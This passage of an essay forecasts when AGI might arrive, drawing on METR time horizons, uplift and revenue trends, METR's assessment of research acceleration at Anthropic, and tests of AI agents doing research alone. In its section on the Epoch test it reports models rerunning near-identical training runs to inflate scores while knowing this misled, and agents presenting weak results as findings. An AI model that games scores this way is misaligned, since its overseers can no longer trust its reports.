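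Still, errors in the starting point have little effect on the final date. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain human times. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the final date by five to eight months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. METR may have had stronger people on its harder tasks, which could still bias the results, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

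### What the calculation hides

The target horizon is much less certain than the trend. Nobody has observed an AI that can replace a company's programmers, so nobody knows what horizon it would have. In April, Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Opus 4.6 was so impressive. That removes 1.6 doublings, or six months at the faster rate. The group had also shortened its estimate of the doubling time partly because of Opus 4.6, so that release brought the forecast date forward in two ways.

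By August the group had become more doubtful, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. An AI might finish year-long tasks from clear instructions and still be unable to replace the engineers who decide what the instructions should be. An Automated Coder is also an earlier milestone than AGI under most definitions. METR's tasks come from software and related fields, and METR expects horizons for other kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

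The trend may also speed up. A straight extrapolation assumes that going from one month to two is as hard as going from one hour to two. But someone who can manage a two-year project can probably manage a four-year one, since much of the skill lies in planning and recovering from mistakes. If AI acquires that skill, each doubling should take less time than the last. Suppose the next doubling takes 4 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches a work-year after 25 months instead of 37, in spring 2028. After 40 months it becomes infinite, which makes no sense as a measurement but fairly describes an AI that is no worse at long tasks than at short ones.

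METR found that a plain exponential fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which is one curve that bends upwards in this way. This is evidence against the bend having already happened, but doesn't rule out a later one. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) found that, across 228 tasks and 26 AIs, a task that took people 30 minutes was hardly more difficult for AI than one that took them two. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. Some of the past growth in horizons was therefore easy to achieve, and a doubling time that includes it may be too short. But GPT-5's horizon was already well past 30 minutes in August 2025, so this doesn't explain the fast growth since then.

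A more serious problem is that benchmark tasks are tidy. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with instructions a newcomer can follow and a result software can score. In an ordinary job, people rely on past conversations and knowledge of how their workplace runs, and often nobody can be sure whether the result is right. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

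OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides data on AI agents' work inside the company. The agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. According to Udinmwen, they succeeded on 79% of checks of training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. Naam compared benchmark-based estimates with data from OpenAI and Google and found that, for the same models, the estimated 80% horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's ratios for the best models imply real-work horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

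A horizon of 12 minutes in autumn 2026 would have to double 13.3 times to reach a work-year. That would happen in early 2031 if each doubling took 4 months, and in mid-2034 if each took 7. Even those dates may be too early, because Naam found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

The 12-minute figure may understate what AI can do. Naam acknowledges that some tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. If a fifth of the tasks that employees assign can't be done as described, no model can reach an 80% success rate at any task length. The gap also looks smaller at a 50% success rate, since completing 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours. OpenAI's agents can evidently do a lot of real research work, but they still need supervision.

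Other tests on real work give similar results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence in November, adding much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, such as designing a new test of AI. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, Newsroom America reports. But Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, where models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. So judgement is improving too, but nobody has a doubling time for it.

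### Extrapolating uplift and revenue

Because the horizon target was so uncertain, the AI Futures Project looked for trends closer to what it wanted to predict. Since August it has favoured coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers' own work. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, and an uplift of 2 means a programmer does two days' work in one. The forecast extrapolates uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds.

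The simple version needs three numbers, and Kokotajlo's medians in August were:

- present uplift: 2
- doubling time of uplift minus 1: 5 months
- uplift at which an Automated Coder exists: 20

Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives May 2028.

The target is easier to reason about than a time horizon because it describes how much work gets done. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the group's full model, delays the date by less than four months. The present uplift is harder to establish. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4 in an internal survey in April. Raising the starting uplift from 1.2 to 4, with everything else unchanged, moves the Automated Coder from May 2029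 to autumn 2027.

The growth rate comes largely from the same employees, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the newest model was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The employees may well exaggerate how much AI helps them. The doubling time is still correct if they always exaggerate by the same proportion, but it is too short if their exaggeration has grown with each release.

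The other method extrapolates revenue. It assumes that what customers pay tracks how useful AI is, and that some level of revenue corresponds to an AI good enough to be an Automated Coder. Companies count revenue, whereas uplift depends on people's impressions. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that Anthropic's annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) had been growing tenfold a year and had reached the $10 billion range by early 2026. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers change their habits, so it can rise without any improvement in the models. The trend also can't last, because another four years of tenfold growth would take $10 billion to $100 trillion, nearly the output of the whole world economy. The method works only if an Automated Coder arrives well before then.

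In August, the three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would be, because the same few people choose the inputs and all three methods feed into the same model, where each sets how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. After weighing the methods and other evidence, the authors still had medians ranging from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Lifland.

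In November, Lifland and colleagues applied the uplift method to research labour as a whole and estimated that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in mid-2028. Extending a graph of how far Anthropic had automated its research tasks gave a date of late 2027. Neither calculation accounts for AI speeding up the research that produces the next AI, which would make both dates earlier.

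## How much could AI speed up the research that leads to AGI?

AI already does part of the work of improving AI. Better AI can speed up that work, which can produce still better AI sooner, so progress could accelerate even if nobody hired more researchers or bought more chips. A straight trend line leaves out this feedback, which is the main reason some forecasters expect AGI as early as 2027.

In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, an AI designs and trains its own successor without people. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that it had not reached this point and that recursive self-improvement was not inevitable, but might come sooner than most institutions were ready for.

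### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Whether AI research keeps getting faster depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much of the work has to wait for experiments.

Suppose a company takes 12 months to make its algorithms twice as efficient. The improved AI makes its research go 1.5 times as fast, but the easiest ideas are gone, so the next doubling takes 1.2 times as much work. That doubling takes 12 × 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 9.6 months, and if the pattern continues, each later doubling takes a fifth less time than the one before. In theory, an infinite number of doublings would fit into five years. But if each doubling takes 1.8 times as much work as the last, the next one takes 14.4 months and the one after that more than 17, so progress slows down even though AI is helping more each time.

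Experiments matter because researchers usually have to test an idea on real chips to find out whether it works. In a simple model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, research speeds up only by the square root of the speed-up in labour. AI would have to make researchers 2.25 times as fast to speed up research by the factor of 1.5 in the example. The gain could be even smaller. If researchers already spent most of their time waiting for results, even infinitely fast thinking would barely speed up their research.

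Nobody knows these numbers well enough to settle the matter from theory, so a measurement from inside a leading company is valuable.

### What METR found at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published such a measurement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the work. The team saw scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models themselves, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

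The published measurement combines benchmark scores using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied the analysis, for example by changing its assumption about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, the estimates ranged from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the wider range better reflects what the benchmarks alone can show. Most of the METR team still settled on about twice the old rate for well-specified tasks, partly because of evidence that it couldn't publish.

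When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Forecasters should probably not assume that the whole industry is moving at Anthropic's speed.

The result also depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic built its Mythos model, followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models make that much harder to believe. But there could have been both a jump and faster progress afterwards. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times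 as steep as before also fit the data well.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI was causing perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff also disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

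A good rival explanation is that Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training as OpenAI, but a year later. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a comment page begun in 2024) that OpenAI's progress on the ordinary Epoch index also became about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then to be a plausible cause. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025.

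METR thinks that causes other than AI contributed to Anthropic's fast progress in late 2025, but that AI is now the main reason it is still fast. However, OpenAI's faster progress continued after 2024 without much help from agents, so a lasting acceleration isn't by itself evidence that AI is the cause.

Most of the evidence that might decide between these explanations is secret. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement. METR also disclosed a possible conflict of interest, because Anthropic had offered one member of the team a job. That person declined the offer, and a colleague without the conflict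 reviewed the work.

Anthropic's own figures are broadly consistent with METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. This agreement makes an error by METR alone less likely, but it isn't independent confirmation, since the data come from the same company.

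### Why doubling progress takes much more than doubling the workers' speed

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by a good deal more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.)

Overall progress here means growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a company normally triples both each year, so its effective compute rises 9-fold. Doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold rise. If training compute still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years. Doubling overall progress therefore requires three times the usual rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithmic efficiency normally rose 9-fold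 a year instead, it would require 2.5 times the usual rate.

Cotra gets 2.5 to 3 under assumptions she considers reasonable, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers' labour is only one ingredient of better algorithms, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

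With no extra compute for experiments, the labour needed rises with the square of the desired speed-up. Going 2 times as fast takes 4 times the labour, and going 3 times as fast takes 9 times.

The result depends heavily on that assumption. If labour counted for two thirds and compute for one third, the answer would be about 3 to 5 instead of 4 to 9. If the weights were reversed, it would be 8 to 27.

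The last adjustment is for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, hiring and growing compute made up for the rising difficulty. At twice the pace, researchers use up the easy ideas twice as quickly, but the company doesn't hire any faster. AI therefore has to help more each month to keep progress at the new speed. Cotra estimates that after several months, AI would need to speed up labour roughly 10 times, and stresses that it could be substantially more or less. This also means that progress would start to slow down again if AI stopped getting more useful to researchers.

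A figure of 10 is close to what Anthropic's employees report. In informal polls in October, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. But they voted with emoji reactions in a chat program, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already found that a staff survey offered little evidence about risk, partly because it was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic's engineers also shipped 8 times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, but Anthropic wrote that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

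### Ten times as fast or ten times as many?

A tenfold speed-up in labour is worth far more than ten times the staff. Cotra compares it to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside, so that they read, think, type and hold meetings ten times as fast.

Suppose a project has ten steps, each of which takes a day and depends on the result of the one before. A researcher in the bubble finishes it in one day. Ten ordinary researchers still need ten days, because they can't start a step until the previous one is finished. They also have to explain things to one another, and some of them will try the same idea. If a team's output grew only with the square root of its size, a team would need a hundred people to do ten times the work of one. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this speed-up however many people it hired.

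The chips in the bubble still run at their normal speed, so a one-day training run feels like a ten-day wait to a researcher working ten times faster. This is why ten times the labour produces only about three times the progress in algorithms.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a useful way to check whether a claimed speed-up is of this kind. If AI gave Anthropic a fourfold speed-up, the company would be just as happy without AI if its technical staff could do four hours' work in every hour. According to the essay, it was very unlikely that AI was giving Anthropic that much when the company introduced Mythos. If Cotra's estimate is right, AI's help has since grown to more than twice that level.

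METR's findings have made Tom Davidson, who studies whether AI could rapidly accelerate its own progress, much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence. A doubling of the pace from extra labour rules out the view, which he has seen economists endorse, that a shortage of experiments makes extra labour nearly useless, but a shortage could still start to matter at three or five times the old pace. Some algorithms may also work only in very large models, so researchers couldn't discover them without bigger training runs.

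Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### From a 1.7-fold speed-up to 2027

The AI Futures Project turned METR's findings into dates for SAR, its milestone for AI that could replace a company's human researchers.

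Lifland and colleagues first separated AI's contribution to the acceleration from other causes, and got a factor of 1.7 for AI. A simple calculation gives a similar number. If overall progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the speedup on a logarithmic scale, AI's factor is 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and other causes account for the remaining factor of 1.15. The same calculation gives AI a factor of 1.2 if overall progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, and 2.4 if it is 3 times as fast.

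The group then used its full model, which simulates many possible futures under different assumptions. Among the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, the median date for reaching SAR was February 2027.

That date deserves less weight than the model's complexity might suggest. So large a speed-up was very unlikely in the model, so the filter removed nearly every simulation and kept only those in which research accelerated unusually quickly. The real world may be like those simulations, or the model may have left something out, in which case they match the real speed-up for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the model's failure but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because AI's help had in reality grown more slowly than in most of the simulations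 that passed the first filter.

They also tried several simpler methods.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of the feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
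| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |

"Research taste" is skill at choosing which experiments to run. The extrapolation assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent rate, with no further acceleration. It gives July or September, depending on how it treats uncertainty in the inputs.

The method based on the Epoch index uses the observation that each extra point of capability has recently added more to research speed than the one before. It gives a date of December 2027 if employees' estimates of their speed-up are accurate. The date is July if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, because the whole speed-up would then have happened in twelve months.

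In Davidson's model, superintelligence arrives within about a year, but only on the assumption that better software is enough to keep the acceleration going. He considers that assumption uncertain.

The latest date, mid-2028, comes from a method that leaves out feedback and relies on employees who may exaggerate. These errors shift the date in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

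The earliest and latest dates in the table are less than a year and a half apart, but the methods behind them are not independent. Most depend on data from Anthropic, and several assume that AI caused most of the recent acceleration. If nostalgebraist is right that AI's share is only 20%, AI's speed-up factor is about 1.15 instead of 1.7. That would be within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year, according to Mowshowitz.

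### What happens when AI does the research alone?

Two tests in 2026 gave AI agents a whole research project and left them to it. The agents failed both.

In October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) described a test that Epoch AI had built around Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training method recently invented by humans in which an AI learns from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not been exposed to it. Epoch gave each model 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, cut off its internet access and asked it to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch then compared the gains from the models' methods with those from the human method.

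On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and when Epoch compared results after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs to get a higher score by luck, and their working notes show that they knew this would be misleading. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A person would have to check everything such an agent reported, which would reduce the benefit of using it.

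Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, and Fable 5.1 tried the same and gave up. Neither matched the original, so even when the models had the right idea, they had trouble making it work.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents more freedom to decide what to do. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing power for experiments and full internet access. The agents had to write papers good enough for a leading conference. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers.

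The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like those of the human researchers. But they tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets, got negative results and presented those as important findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though none of their own AI reviews had recommended acceptance. The authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

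Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, the scores were not close to the threshold. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

### How AI can speed up research that it can't do alone

METR measured how fast a company improves its models when people and AI work together, while Epoch and Kirgis et al. measured what AI does without people. AI could greatly speed up the joint work and still fail when working alone.

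Suppose a researcher spends nine days on a project writing the code and running and repairing the experiments, and one day deciding what to try and judging what the results mean. If AI does the nine days' work almost instantly, the project goes ten times faster, even though the AI made none of the important decisions. If the researcher also needs a day to check for the kind of misleading claims that Epoch found, the speed-up drops to fivefold. In either case, removing the researcher would leave a fast agent that lacks the judgement to choose worthwhile work, much like the agents in both tests.

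Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks involved in developing AI and rated how far AI automates each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. A company can speed up its research a great deal by automating some of these tasks, even if others still need people.

The capability scores in METR's assessment also come mostly from tasks with clear answers. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on Epoch's ordinary work, including planning research projects, and the best models scored 65%. In Hong's later tests, six models fell short of Epoch's standard, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Progress on the index can therefore double without research judgement improving at the same rate.

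Some of the gap may come from differences between the models. Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8, while Anthropic's staff in October had stronger internal models and could spend far more on running them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models, and Epoch plans to repeat its own. If the newer agents succeed, the 2027 forecasts will look much more plausible.

For now, the two tests count most against the earliest date. In the median simulation behind the February 2027 forecast, AI has the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. Such an AI should not abandon its best ideas within ten hours or mistake a weak negative result for a discovery. The tests count less against late 2027 or 2028, because AI's judgement would have more time to improve.

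They hardly count against faster progress in general. If Anthropic kept up twice its old pace for five years, it would make ten years' worth of progress by the start of 2032, when a project funded now with a five-year lead time would deliver. At the 1.4-fold rate that METR found across all developers, the industry would make seven years' worth. By Cotra's reasoning, AI would have to become steadily more helpful to sustain either pace, but people could still be choosing the experiments.

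## What could make AGI arrive later?

Faster research brings AGI closer only if researchers are using methods that can lead to it and are able to continue their work. Many people who expect AGI in the 2040s or later accept that AI is improving quickly, but they doubt that current methods will be enough or that companies can afford to keep pursuing them for long. Governments could also decide to slow AI development.

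### What today's AI still does badly

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Scaling up means training the same kind of model with more data and computing power. Some of them may still have expected AGI soon, for example by 2028, if they thought it needed only one more invention. Companies have also changed their approach since the survey, with much more reinforcement learning and better software for agents.

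Sceptics disagree about what current AI lacks. Sarma and colleagues cite the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who argues that models trained to predict text have no internal model of how the world works and can't plan. Even LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI might take only "several years if not a decade", though he thought it could take much longer.

AGI could also arrive later if models remain unable to learn on the job as people do. If a manager tells a new accountant once that a certain client always sends receipts late, the accountant will still know it next year. A language model stops changing when its training ends, so it can use such a fact only if software adds a written note to its input. Models also need far more examples than people do to learn a skill during training.

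Keeping notes can help a model a lot in unfamiliar environments. GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in such environments, once software preserved its reasoning between requests. Slow learning is also less of a problem for a model than for a person, because a company can train a model once and copy it to every customer, while every accountant has to learn separately. Copying helps most with skills that many workplaces share, and less with unwritten knowledge specific to one office, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test.

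Reliability is easier to measure. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, an original and three close variants, and each model tried every question six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of tries. The paper calculated that these five would get all four questions in a group right four times in a row, which takes sixteen correct answers, 86% of the time on average.

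If errors fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get sixteen in a row right only 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time. A company could in principle find such weak spots by testing, but it would need many tests. When one of the better models failed in a group of four near-identical questions, it usually failed on only one and got the other three right every time.

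Small error rates matter most in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time, and never notices a mistake, would finish a 100-step task correctly about 5% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would succeed about 90% of the time. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so neither figure is a prediction, but the difference shows how much the last few percentage points of per-step accuracy matter.

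People make mistakes too. Individual testers answered 91% of the original questions correctly, lower than the best models' single-try scores. The comparison is loose because the testers didn't see the variants, but the selection of questions favoured people. Kelly and colleagues kept a variant only if at least one of seven earlier models had failed on it, and dropped originals that fewer than three of four people could solve. The models are also improving fast. On the sixteen-in-a-row measure, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50% and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 74%.

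Perception looks like the harder problem to fix. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, mostly by miscounting objects or misjudging a position or direction. Longer reasoning hardly helped with these questions. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on vision. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of perception, eight models all failed on 16% of the 2,876 items in each of three runs. GPT-6 Astra, tested later, came first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities the benchmark covers.

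How much poor visual perception delays AGI depends on the definition of AGI. A system that can't count overlapping keys will have trouble with physical work, which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) includes. It may also misread charts and drawings in desk jobs, which would count against it under the definition used by LEAP, the expert panel. But AI research consists largely of text and code, so this weakness is a weak reason to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) later.

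### Could the missing piece be an idea?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on the theory of AI alignment, argued in 2023 that forecasts based on computing power leave out the need for new ideas. In his view, AGI requires a number of deep ideas about intelligence, comparable to probability theory or to gradient descent, the method by which neural networks learn. A few unusually good thinkers produce such ideas, often one after another, because each depends on the last. Companies have greatly increased their number of chips but not the number of people doing this kind of thinking, and most new researchers extend existing ideas. So even if computing power grows as forecast, AGI may arrive later because the necessary ideas are still missing.

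Benson-Tilsen also objects to the common argument that AGI must be near because nobody can see what is stopping it. A bridge stays up because somebody knew how to build it, not because nobody can see a reason for it to fall. His own guess, which he stressed was very rough, was a 3% to 10% chance of AGI in the following 10 to 15 years, with a median around 2075.

Mathematics is a good test of this argument because its hard problems often seem to need new ideas. In 2026, AI contributed to a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers, and to progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. These results show that AI can do more than repeat solutions from its training data, which some people doubted in 2023.

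Benson-Tilsen's claim is narrower, though. A proof can combine known tools in a way nobody had tried, and a machine that can try millions of combinations has an advantage at that. Computers can also check proofs, which makes mathematics unusually well suited to reinforcement learning. Benson-Tilsen said he would be impressed if an AI, on its own, came up with many concepts that mathematicians found as interesting as the ones people invent. It will take some years to see which of AI's concepts mathematicians keep using. Inventing a new way to train AI is closer to this kind of work than finding a proof is, and the models in Epoch AI's October test did poorly at it.

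When AGI arrives depends heavily on how many essential ideas are still missing. Suppose researchers have to find these ideas one after another, and find them at random times, averaging one every five years. The table gives the chance that they find them all between the start of 2027 and the start of 2032. The last column assumes that AI doubles the rate at which they find ideas.

| Ideas still missing | One idea every five years | Twice as fast with AI |
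|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 86% |
| 2 | 26% | 59% |
| 3 | 8% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5% |

Nobody knows how many ideas are still missing. Someone who thought all four rows equally likely would put the chance at about 24%, or 46% if AI doubles the rate. The second figure may be too high, because AI has so far helped researchers more with testing ideas than with coming up with them. There may also be no missing ideas, in which case the calculation is irrelevant.

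### Running short of money, chips and text

Even if current methods are good enough to reach AGI, companies may not be able to afford to keep scaling them up. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues. At the lower rate, if the price of a given amount of computation falls by a third each year, the cost of the largest training run grows about 2.7-fold a year. If that run costs $1 billion today, its equivalent would cost about $50 billion in four years and $360 billion in six. For comparison, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta together were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure in 2025.

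The growth therefore has to slow around the end of the decade, unless AI earns its developers far more money or chips get cheaper much faster. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so companies can't quickly fix a shortage of either, whatever they are willing to pay.

Training text may also run out. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that sometime between 2026 and 2032, language models will have used up the high-quality public text written by people. Developers can train models on text written by other models, or rely more on reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so a shortage of human text would probably slow progress most in the areas where AI is already weakest.

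A slowdown in inputs would delay AGI much more if AGI were still far off when the slowdown began. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months until the end of 2028 and then only once a year. If the best models could reliably complete three-hour tasks in spring 2026, the slowdown would move the date when they can complete a work-year task from mid-2029 to early 2030. But if the right starting point is OpenAI's figure for real work, about 12 minutes in autumn 2026, the date would move from early 2031 to 2035. The limits on inputs therefore matter mainly to people who trust the workplace data more than the benchmarks.

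The best argument against a chip shortage delaying AGI is that better algorithms can make up for scarce chips. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that algorithms already matter a great deal. But researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so a severe shortage would slow progress on algorithms too.

### From a capable model to a changed economy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because reorganising work is slow. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for one large electric motor gained little until they rebuilt their factories around many small motors. A hospital that buys a diagnostic AI likewise has to settle who is liable for its mistakes, satisfy the regulator and change what its doctors do.

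The evidence on how quickly AI is being adopted is mixed. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a hospital. Sarma and colleagues report that research on the Danish labour market found minimal effects on the wider economy through early 2024. That period ended before AI agents could do hours of work on their own, so the result is weak evidence about the present. Spending on AI has since grown very quickly, as Anthropic's revenue shows. This growth suggests that customers are using AI, though they may not have changed much else.

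People who expect faster change reply that AGI, unlike electricity, could help install itself. It could learn an office's procedures, write the software needed to connect itself to the old systems, and train the staff. That would remove much of the delay, but a regulator could still refuse to approve a product, and a trade union could still refuse to accept it.

Slow adoption delays the economic effects of AGI much more than it delays AGI itself. The AI Futures Project's milestones concern what AI can do, so a company could reach SAR or TED-AI (AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work) inside its own data centres before any hospital had changed its routines. HLMI doesn't depend on adoption either. LEAP's date would be somewhat later, because its definition requires AGI to be on sale. If "AGI" meant that AI was doing most of the economy's intellectual work, slow adoption could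 delay it by decades if Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

Slow adoption can delay AGI indirectly, because customers pay less for AI and developers then have less money for chips. But AI companies are among the keenest users of AI, and they can use it in their own research without waiting for anyone else to reorganise. Better AI and faster research can therefore reinforce each other well before the rest of the economy adapts.

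### How much time would a deliberate slowdown buy?

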